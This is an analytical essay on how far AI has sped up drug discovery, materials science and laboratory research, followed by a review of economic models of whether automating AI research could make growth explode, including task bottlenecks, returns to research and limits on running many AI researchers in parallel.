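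Cost estimates vary much more. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a consultancy's review, cites a Tufts University estimate of about $2.6 billion per approved drug, which includes the cost of failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières rejects this estimate and points to non-profit developers that have spent $50 million to $186 million. If about 80% of the cost falls in clinical development, as the consultancy McKinsey estimates, making discovery free would let the same money produce at most 1.25 times as many drugs.

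### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

AI-discovered drugs do unusually well in phase 1. According to ProMarket, Boston Consulting Group examined about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached trials and found that 80% to 90% passed phase 1, compared with a historical norm of about half. In phase 2 the pass rate fell to about 40%, which the firm considered ordinary.

IQVIA's newer analysis is fairer because it compares small companies that use AI with small companies that don't. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that over the most recent three years the AI group had a phase 1 success rate of 75%, well above its peers', and a phase 2 rate about equal to theirs. Too few AI-enabled drugs have completed phase 3 to analyse.

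The data firm PitchBook considers the same 40% success rate in phase 2 an improvement, because it puts the industry average at 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. But AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. If the 40% means four successes in ten, drugs with a true success rate of 29% would do at least that well about a third of the time. Ten trials are far too few to tell whether PitchBook is right.

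PitchBook also suggests that better choice of targets may explain the phase 1 results, but this seems unlikely because phase 1 doesn't test whether the target matters to the disease. A better explanation is that AI helps chemists design molecules that the body absorbs well and tolerates, properties on which they have plenty of data. Most of the AI-enabled programmes that Roland describes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. A smaller share used it to find the target, and an improvement in phase 2 would have to come from better targets.

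None of this has changed the industry's overall success rate, and AI has discovered too few drugs to change it much. In the 2024 analysis that IntuitionLabs cites, AI had discovered only 67 of 6,147 drugs in clinical development, about 1%. Even if those drugs succeeded twice as often as the rest, the overall rate would rise by only about a hundredth of its value.

### Faster discovery or better odds?

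A simple calculation shows how much each kind of improvement would help. In this example, a disease has no good treatment, and one project to develop a drug for it starts each year. Each project spends three years finding a candidate, one year on animal tests and ten years on trials and review, and has an 8% chance of success. It takes an average of 12.5 projects to get the first success, so the successful project starts an average of 11.5 years after the first one. Adding the 14 years it takes to complete, patients get a drug an average of 25.5 years after the first project starts.

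| Change | Average years until the first approved drug |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5 |
| AI finds candidates instantly | 22.5 |
| Trials and review take seven years instead of ten | 22.5 |
| Phase 2 success rises from 29% to 40% | 22.1 |
| Two projects start each year instead of one | 19.8 |
| Overall success doubles to 16% | 19.3 |
| AI finds candidates instantly and success doubles | 16.3 |

Instant discovery brings the drug three years closer, while doubling the success rate brings it about six years closer because fewer projects fail before one succeeds, even though each takes as long as before. Cheap discovery could also let companies start twice as many projects, which is nearly as good for patients, but someone would have to fund twice as many trials and recruit the participants.

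The benefit of a higher success rate also depends on the phase. Tufts researchers put the average cost of testing a drug at about $25 million in phase 1, $59 million in phase 2 and $255 million in phase 3, in 2013 dollars. At those costs, raising phase 1 success from 52% to 75% produces 44% more approved drugs from the same number of candidates, but only 9% more per dollar spent on trials, because most of the additional drugs that pass phase 1 fail in later, more expensive phases. Raising phase 2 success from 29% to 40% yields 20% more approved drugs per dollar. So far AI has achieved the phase 1 improvement, but the phase 2 improvement is still needed. IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* likewise finds that success in phases 2 and 3 matters most. A company that moves from the median to the top quarter in phase 2 would save $383 million per approval.

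### The two leading candidates

By October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs. The most advanced drug for which AI chose both the target and the molecule is Insilico's rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease progressively scars the lungs and affects about 5 million people, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, which led the rentosertib trial.

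Insilico's software identified a protein called TNIK as the target and generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate for animal testing. After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, researchers in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98 millilitres with the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with the placebo.

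This is encouraging but weak evidence that the drug works. The 71 patients were split into four groups of about 18. AJMC gives the 95% confidence interval for the placebo group as a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76. If results in the highest-dose group varied about as much, the interval for the difference between that group and the placebo group runs from roughly −17 to +254 millilitres, which includes zero. Most quality-of-life measures were inconclusive, though patients on the highest dose reported less trouble with coughing. Side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

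The phase 3 trial should provide a much better answer. Insilico treated the first patient on 9 September 2026 and plans to enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China, with 52 weeks of treatment. Even with very fast enrolment, results are unlikely before 2028.

Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is further along, but whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed. In June 2026 it beat Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, an approved rival, in a phase 3 trial (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). More than 35% of patients taking it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate with Sotyktu. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

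The companies Nimbus and Schrödinger designed zasocitinib for a known target, mainly by simulating the physics of how molecules bind. They began around 2016, so if approval comes on schedule, the drug will have taken about 11 years, even with good computational design, a known target and success at every stage. Other computer-designed drugs have failed late in development or harmed patients. Schrödinger stopped work on a cancer drug in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment, according to IntuitionLabs.

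### AlphaFold

Before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, determining the shape of one protein could take a laboratory months or years. AlphaFold predicts a shape in minutes to hours, and by 2022 the company had published more than 200 million predictions. Demis Hassabis, who led the company at the time of the breakthrough, called it "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", as quoted in Ran Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*.

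That figure comes from multiplying 200 million proteins by five years each. It measures the time needed to determine the structures by experiment, which greatly overstates their value. Nobody would have funded a five-year project on most of these proteins, and many of the predictions will never be used.

Studies of what happened next are more informative. Besides the growth in basic research that Hill and Stein found, experiments also seem to have increased. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which DeepMind publicised in 2025, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Productive laboratories may have adopted the tool sooner, so AlphaFold probably did not cause all of that increase. But the finding suggests that predictions complement experiments, because users would have submitted fewer structures if predictions had simply replaced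 experiments.

*Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes DeepMind's strategy as a search for "root node" bottlenecks, problems whose solution opens up many others. Protein structure fits that description in basic biology, but less well in drug development, where it is only one of many steps. DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team in 2026, and *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, 2026) explains that the system had largely accomplished its task. A 14-year drug project that started in 2021 from one of AlphaFold's first published structures would reach patients around 2035, so it is too early to judge from drug approvals how much AlphaFold helped.

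### Materials that exist only on a computer

In November 2023 DeepMind announced that another system, GNoME, had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. DeepMind considered about 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth making. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Some of the listed compounds contained radioactive elements too scarce for any practical use.

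In the same month, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making predicted compounds. Software chose recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other software compared each product's X-ray pattern with the expected one and chose the next recipe. The team reported that in 17 days the A-Lab tried about 350 recipes and made 41 of 58 target compounds. At that rate, one such laboratory would need more than 400 years to make GNoME's 380,000 compounds.

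Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the software had matched many patterns poorly. The predictions also assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but similar elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions of known compounds. The Berkeley team accepted that a person could have analysed the patterns better but maintained that the A-Lab had made its targets.

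The critics make a convincing case on novelty. They also show that the system was held back by its inability to reliably identify what it had made, even though its robots could mix and heat powders around the clock. A fast laboratory can base its next decision on misidentified products, so unreliable checking does more damage there than in a slow one.

Computer screening took a small share of the time even in a project that ended with a working device. In January 2024 Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported narrowing 32 million possible battery materials to 18 in 80 hours. The whole project, including making one of the materials and testing it in a prototype, took almost nine months, so screening accounted for a little over 1% of the time. Getting a new material from discovery to market takes far longer, typically 10 to 20 years according to the US government's Materials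 Genome Initiative, which began in 2011.

One widely cited result still circulates but is not evidence that AI has sped up materials discovery. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote that scientists at a company who received an AI tool discovered 44% more materials. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research contained in the paper", according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

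### Faster laboratories

Automated laboratories have since done better on narrower problems. In 2025 a group at North Carolina State University reported a system that varies the chemicals flowing through a narrow channel and takes a measurement every half-second, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. It collected at least ten times as much data as the group's earlier method. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that Ginkgo's automated laboratory had tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures that an AI model designed for making a protein without living cells. The cost of making the protein fell by 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram.

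Both systems run one kind of experiment that is quick and gives an easily measured result. The Ginkgo result covers one test protein, and people still had to prepare and load materials. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, says that automation works mostly for some chemistry experiments, that it becomes much harder with animals, and that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Automation has therefore eased the bottleneck most where experiments were already fairly quick.

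In 2026 a start-up called Capable announced that it could go from an AI's drug design to experimental data, including tests in mice, within 24 hours. Blekhman notes that design is only one of the six parts of Capable's platform. The others include synthesis, quality control and testing. To speed these up, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory rather than from AI.

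But faster design and faster laboratory work reinforce each other. Suppose a normal cycle takes two days of design and 40 days of synthesis and testing. Instant design saves about 5% of the time. In a laboratory that does the synthesis and testing in one day, instant design cuts the cycle from three days to one, so the same AI makes the work three times as fast. Faster design is therefore a good reason to build a faster laboratory, much as high-speed steel was a reason to build stronger lathes.

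### A growing backlog of ideas

The best survey of how scientists see these changes is in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It draws on responses from 637 American and British scientists and on 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's AI model. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

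A scientist who works 45 hours a week and saves seven of them does the same work about 1.2 times as fast. Checking AI's output may reduce the gain. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on this checking, which Mihai Codreanu calls a "verification tax" in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Scientists in health and the life sciences, who often have to verify a prediction in a laboratory, reported the highest share.

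A survey like this can show what scientists believe about their own time and where they feel held up. With 637 answers, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 41% and 25%. But the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI, and people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. The researchers didn't count discoveries or compare these scientists with similar ones who had no access to AI. They also didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, as Codreanu acknowledges.

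A growing backlog doesn't mean that research has slowed, since testing may have sped up too. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year can even benefit from a backlog, because it has more ideas to choose from, provided it can tell which are promising. A commenter on Blekhman's essay suggests checking this by testing a few of the AI's lower-ranked ideas alongside its top-ranked ones and comparing their success rates. If the top-ranked ideas do no better, the laboratory gains nothing from the longer list.

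Usage records are consistent with the survey. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. About 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this is weak evidence that it will, because people who sign up for a tool are likely to believe in it.

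Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), whose lead authors include Benjamin Jones, analysed 207,000 research sessions and set out scenarios for different fields. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports an estimated gain of roughly twofold in computational areas with current technology, and up to 16-fold in the most favourable case. It also reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. These are calculations of what AI could do, and no one has yet measured such gains in the rate of discovery.

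### Waiting for institutions

Blekhman believes that AI will eventually transform science but that it does little about what slows biomedical research now. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, recruiting patients takes years, and ethics committees, data agreements and peer reviewers add more delay. He points out that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of that time. He would rather see agencies decide on grants within four weeks and journals publish within two.

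The 5% is an illustration, and he gives no measurement to support it. It also leaves out the possibility that better hypotheses reduce the number of experiments needed, which in drug development could matter more than the time spent forming hypotheses. Many of his delays also overlap. A scientist who is waiting for a grant or a mouse usually works on something else, so a delay that doubles the length of a project may reduce a laboratory's yearly output by much less than half. For patients waiting for a particular treatment, though, the length of the project matters more than the laboratory's output.

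AI companies have a similar view of where the problem lies. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that many aspects of faster drug development have "more to do with policy and operational bottlenecks" than with scientific ability. The companies are more hopeful than Blekhman mainly because they expect people to fix those bottlenecks.

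Some of them look fixable. Faster enrolment is the largest opportunity to shorten trials, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*, and nothing in biology requires a long gap between one trial and the next. Drugs can also be tested against a shared placebo group. Testing three drugs separately takes six equal groups of patients, but sharing one placebo group reduces that to four, a third fewer patients. Britain's RECOVERY trial used a shared comparison group in 2020, along with simple forms and hospitals across the country. Within about 100 days, it showed that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths among Covid patients on ventilators by about a third.

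Conditions were unusually favourable, since hospitals were full of eligible patients and the researchers needed only 28 days of follow-up. Faster regulators can also help, but less than many people assume. Instant review would shorten the 10.5 years in the BIO figures to 9.2. Better enrolment and shorter gaps could save more, perhaps as much as the three years that instant discovery would save, but they can't shorten the follow-up. Even if Insilico had enrolled all 320 patients on the first day of its phase 3 trial, it would still have to wait 52 weeks for the last measurement.

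## Can feedback between fields overcome the slowest one?

A field with slow experiments can still gain from progress elsewhere. Better chips run more capable AI, which can help design the next chips and find drug targets. A richer economy can pay for more clinical trials. Economists have asked whether such feedback could make growth speed up indefinitely despite the slow fields. The strength of the feedback depends largely on how tasks combine within each field.

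### The last manual task

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), studied the conditions under which automated research makes growth *explosive*, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising and output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose technology initially grows by 2% a year, and its growth rate rises in proportion to the square root of its level. Growth reaches 4% once technology has improved fourfold, which takes 50 years. The next doubling of the growth rate takes 25 years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so technology becomes infinite after 100 years.

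If machines did all research, new ideas would raise output, higher output would fund more machines, and those machines would find more ideas. But ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In the model, growth explodes if doubling the level of technology less than doubles the research needed to keep it growing at the same rate. Automating all production but no research has a milder effect. Growth keeps rising as long as ideas keep coming, but output stays finite at every date.

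When σ is below 1, these explosions require machines to do everything. If people still have to do even a small share of research tasks, progress comes to depend on the number of people doing them, because machines make all the other tasks abundant. A one-time rise in automation still helps, but growth later returns to its old rate.

Growth can stay higher if automation never stops. Suppose machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks every year and σ is 0.5. Total research output then grows by 4% a year without any new researchers. Half of that growth comes from having more people on each remaining task, and half from those tasks making up less of the work. If each 1% advance makes the next one about 3% harder, which is roughly the estimate for the whole economy, technology grows by about 1.3% a year indefinitely, which is useful but not explosive.

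When σ is 1, partial automation can be enough. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and growth explodes if a 1% advance in ideas raises output by more than 0.5%. (The last step of the published proof was wrong, as Charles Jones notes in a corrected copy, but the economist Phil Trammell supplied a correct one.)

Full automation would not remove every bottleneck either. Computers calculate about 100 billion times faster than they did in the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient. Greater intelligence cannot change Carnot's theorem, which limits the share of heat that any engine can turn into work.

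### Returns to research

The strength of the feedback depends on how much progress extra research produces in each field. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared the growth of research effort with the growth of its results. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, doubling about every two years, while the research effort behind it grew by about 7% a year. Each doubling of effort so went with about five doublings of the number of transistors. For the US economy as a whole, productivity grew only about a third as fast as research effort.

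This ratio, often called *r*, is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if it is below 1, progress slows. For example, doubling the researchers makes the software 2.3 times as good if *r* is 1.2, but only 1.7 times as good if *r* is 0.8.

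| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.3 |
| Chess engines | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.3–1.4 |
| Language models | 1.9 |
| Automated problem solvers | 3.5 |
| Chips | 5 |

The five software figures come from work collected in Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The figures are rough; the one for language models, for example, ranges from 1.1 to 3.2. Most of them measure how much less computing a program needs for the same result, so they leave out programs that can do something new.

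### A network of fields

Spillovers can make growth explode in a group of fields even if some of them would slow down alone. Suppose each 1% advance makes the next one 3% harder in a slow field and 0.2% harder in a fast one, which are about the rates for the whole economy and for chips. A 1% advance in either field also raises research output in the other by 1%. Growth explodes if the product of the two spillovers exceeds the product of the two rates of diminishing returns. Here the products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so growth explodes. Once the explosion is under way, the fast field grows about 3.3 times as fast as the slow one, so the gap between them keeps widening even though the slow field also keeps speeding up. If the spillovers were half as strong, their product would be 0.25, which is less than 0.6, and growth would not explode.

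Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extended this to an economy with three kinds of research and a production sector. Growth explodes if

1 × software + 5 × chips + 0.53 × other research + 1 × production > 1

where each name stands for the share of that sector's human work that AI takes over. The condition is a weighted sum, so a large enough share in one sector can make up for none in another.

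The weights come from tracing the effects of a 1% increase in the AI workforce through the economy. The size of that workforce depends on software quality, chip performance per dollar, and spending on chips.

- If AI does all software research, effort there rises by 1%. With r at about 1, software improves by 1%, and so the AI workforce grows by another 1%. The weight is 1.
- If AI does all chip research, an r of 5 turns 1% more effort into chips that are 5% better. The weight is 5.
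- If AI does all the work in production, output eventually rises by 1%, once firms have invested in enough buildings and equipment to match. The economy spends a fixed share of output on chips, so chip spending also rises by 1%. The weight is 1.
- If AI does all other research, productivity rises by 0.32%. Matching investment raises the gain in output to 0.53%, because labour earns about 60% of income and 0.32/0.6 is 0.53. The weight is 0.53.

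When AI does only part of a sector's work, the effect shrinks in proportion. If the four effects add up to more than 1%, each round of growth in the AI workforce leads to a bigger one.

Chip research counts most because its returns have diminished least, even though it employs few people. AI that did just over 20% of chip research and nothing else would be enough for an explosion, while AI that did all research outside software and chips would reach only 0.53. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, that automating a task in chip research matters about ten times as much as automating one in production. The formula gives five times for that comparison, and ten is close to the ratio between chip research and other research.

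The weight of 5 may also be too high. It is based on the assumption that AI could replace every input to chip research, including laboratories and equipment. If human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, as Forethought assumes, the weight falls to 3.

### How much automation is enough?

If AI takes over the same share of work in every sector, the threshold is 1 divided by the sum of the weights, or 13%. It would be 18% with a weight of 3 for chips. These are shares of the work people do now, which excludes tasks that ordinary machines took over long ago. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. In their simulations, output becomes infinite after 16 years if AI does 15% of the work in every sector, and after nine years if it does 20%.

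Their best-known case has AI doing all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors. The sum is then 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05, or about 1.33, and the explosion takes about six years. With 20% automation in every sector, the sum is higher, at 1.51, but the explosion takes longer. The sum therefore determines whether growth explodes but not when. Full automation of software research probably acts faster because the whole AI workforce immediately works on a technology that was already improving quickly.

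No company has yet reached that point. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI is doing a growing share of the company's development work but can't yet design and develop its own successor unaided.

The result also depends on r for AI software, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge they had to estimate partly from chess engines. With 5% automation elsewhere, the sum exceeds 1 only if r for software is above about 0.67. The chess estimate, from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, is 0.83, but its margin of error runs from 0.53 to 1.12. Chess engines are also an odd stand-in for language models, because they are small programs with a single, easily measured goal, and their developers can test a change by playing thousands of games overnight.

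The authors also caution that they assume the economy always invests the same shares of output in chips and research. The history of world population shows how much this assumption can matter. Forethought uses population growth as an example of explosive feedback, since more people produced more food and ideas, which supported more people. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. But it has not doubled since 2000 and is unlikely to do so again, because people who could afford more children chose to have fewer. Feedback between fields could weaken in the same way if people spent the extra output on something other than chips and research, or it could strengthen if high returns led them to invest more.

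### When AI's weight shrinks

The condition depends on combining tasks with a geometric mean, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. In that case (σ = 1), AI's weight stays the same however large the AI workforce becomes.

If σ is below 1, AI's weight shrinks as AI becomes more abundant. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in a sector and starts with 20% of the weight, and σ is 0.5. If the AI workforce grows 100-fold while the number of people stays the same, AI's weight falls to about 0.25%. A sum that began well above 1 soon drops below it, and growth slows before it becomes explosive.

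Google DeepMind's experience fits this better than it fits σ = 1. If AI did a quarter of the tasks in AI research and the AI workforce grew tenfold in a year, that growth alone would produce 1.8 times as much research under the geometric mean. The company reported no significant speed-up. However, AI's share of the research there may be well under a quarter, and nobody outside the company knows how much its AI workforce grew.

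AI can keep its weight if it takes over new tasks quickly enough. The ratio of manual to automated tasks has to fall at least (1 − σ) times as fast as the ratio of AI labour to human labour rises. If AI does 20% of tasks, there are four manual tasks for each automated one. If σ is 0.5 and AI labour grows 100-fold relative to human labour, that ratio must fall tenfold, from 4 to 0.4, which means AI has to do 71% of the tasks.

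| Growth of AI labour relative to human labour | Share AI must do, σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 times | 39% | 71% | 86% |
| 10,000 times | 61% | 96% | 99.4% |
| 1 million times | 80% | 99.6% | 99.97% |

Past automation was far slower than this. Jones and Tonetti, using estimates from ChatGPT, find that the ratio of manual to automated tasks fell by about 3% a year between 1950 and 2023. At σ = 0.3, that is fast enough only if machine labour grows no more than about 4% a year relative to human labour, but computing capacity for AI has been doubling in less than a year. This is much of the reason Jones and Tonetti forecast slower growth.

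The condition must eventually fail if any task can never be automated, because the ratio then has a floor, but reaching that floor may take a long time. A permanent human task therefore rules out infinite output but still allows a very large acceleration first. If AI starts with 20% of tasks and people always have to do 3%, the AI workforce could grow about 17,000-fold at σ = 0.5, or about 1,000-fold at σ = 0.3, before AI's weight had to start falling.

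The calibrated model also treats all production as one sector, so it leaves out Baumol's cost disease, which could slow growth even if AI's weight within every workplace did not fall.

### Is AI taking over AI research fast enough?

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research centre, tested a similar condition for a single field in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He asks whether progress in AI software could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks and do more work per chip, fast enough to keep up the acceleration as new ideas get harder to find.

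Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI takes over tasks using the *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Longer tasks make up a smaller share of the work, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of what remains. He attributes 46% of the growth in the horizon to better software and the rest to more computing power, which doesn't count when the number of chips is fixed.

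On these figures, with σ at 0.61, AI takes over tasks 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires. The same formula gives 1.9 times at σ = 0.3 and 1.35 times at σ = 0, where the slowest task sets the pace. So even a strict bottleneck between tasks does not prevent an explosion if AI eventually automates every task and always reaches the next one soon enough.

The estimate for work per chip is much closer to the threshold for an explosion. Work per chip has grown about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in logarithmic terms), while the number of researchers has grown 2.4-fold (0.86). The ratio of the logarithmic rates is 1.07, barely above the 1 that an explosion requires. When Tadepalli drew each input at random from a plausible range, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this figure is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Work per chip was the tighter limit in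 80% of cases, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

The figure for tasks is probably too optimistic. Tadepalli took the spread of task lengths from 96 tasks that METR uses to test models, and METR didn't choose them to match the mix of work in an AI company. If each doubling of the horizon removed 60% of the remaining human work, more than 90% of it would disappear every year. That is hard to reconcile with how many of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person in October. His lowest estimate, 30% per doubling, seems more believable, though even that would be very fast. The model also leaves out a shortage of computing power for experiments, which could stop an explosion that both conditions allow.

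METR (2026) also left the question open after two of its researchers helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They considered several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They are least certain about how much improvements in the models speed up research on AI software.

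### Adding chips and robots

Forethought, a research organisation, estimates how likely each of three feedback loops would be to sustain accelerating progress after AI had automated all the work of improving AI. It leaves aside regulation and other human choices.

| Feedback loop | Estimated r | Chance of acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves its software | about 1 | 50% | 50% |
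| AI designs better chips | about 4 | 65% | 75% |
| AI and robots build more chips | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The returns from different loops add up, as they do in the weighted sum, so several loops can explode together even if none could alone. The robot loop is the most likely to work because it hardly needs new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, which already puts r at 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r further. Scarce materials could lower r, but innovation has more than made up for past shortages.

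The chances are judgements. For chip design, for example, Forethought starts with an r of 5, multiplies it by 0.6 to count only people's thinking, doubles it because better chips also allow smarter models, and then lowers it to 4 because easy improvements run out. Despite such a high r, the chance is only 65% because experts think the current type of chip is approaching physical limits.

These estimates also add little independent support to the network model. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the model, works at Forethought, and the 2025 note drew on unpublished mathematics by two of his co-authors, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden.

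If Forethought is right about robots, physical work would speed up the other loops instead of slowing them down. But the robots would have to do every job involved in building a chip factory, including installing equipment and finding faults. Twice as many robots can't build twice as many factories if one of those jobs still needs a scarce human specialist.

### How many researchers can work at once?

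Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. The models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible. A second identical factory doubles output, whereas a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results. In his example, no number of engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find,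 install and test improvements over several rounds.

He therefore adds another input, which he calls *parallelization technology*. It includes anything that lets more researchers work at once, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. This slowest-input rule applies even after AI has automated every task.

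For example, suppose each doubling in the quality of AI software doubles the number of AI researchers and makes the next advance 1.6 times as hard. With no limit on working together, progress gets 25% faster with each doubling. Now suppose there are already more researchers than the company can use at once. The outcome depends on how much each doubling raises the number it can use:

- If that number at least doubles, progress still gets 25% faster each time.
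- If it rises 1.8-fold, progress gets only 12.5% faster. Growth still explodes, but later.
- If it rises 1.6-fold, progress continues at a constant rate and never explodes.

AI research can't escape the limit by running every possible experiment at once. Each step in training a model needs the result of the one before, so more chips allow more training runs but don't shorten any of them. Researchers also need to avoid duplicating work and to learn from each other's results. AIs may do this much better than people, since they can share code and records instantly and don't need years of training. Trammell expects a large but finite one-time gain from this. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

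Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. He thinks ways of working together have usually improved fast enough, and that AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous. The limit applies to research, so it wouldn't stop robots from building more robots to a design that already works.

His argument weakens any forecast with a date, such as the six years in the network model, because such forecasts assume that very large numbers of AI researchers would be useful straight away. Almost nobody has measured the limit, so we don't know how much the argument weakens these forecasts. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far each group gets in a fixed time. The experiment would need careful design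 because progress also slows when the easy improvements run out, which would be hard to distinguish from too many agents getting in each other's way.
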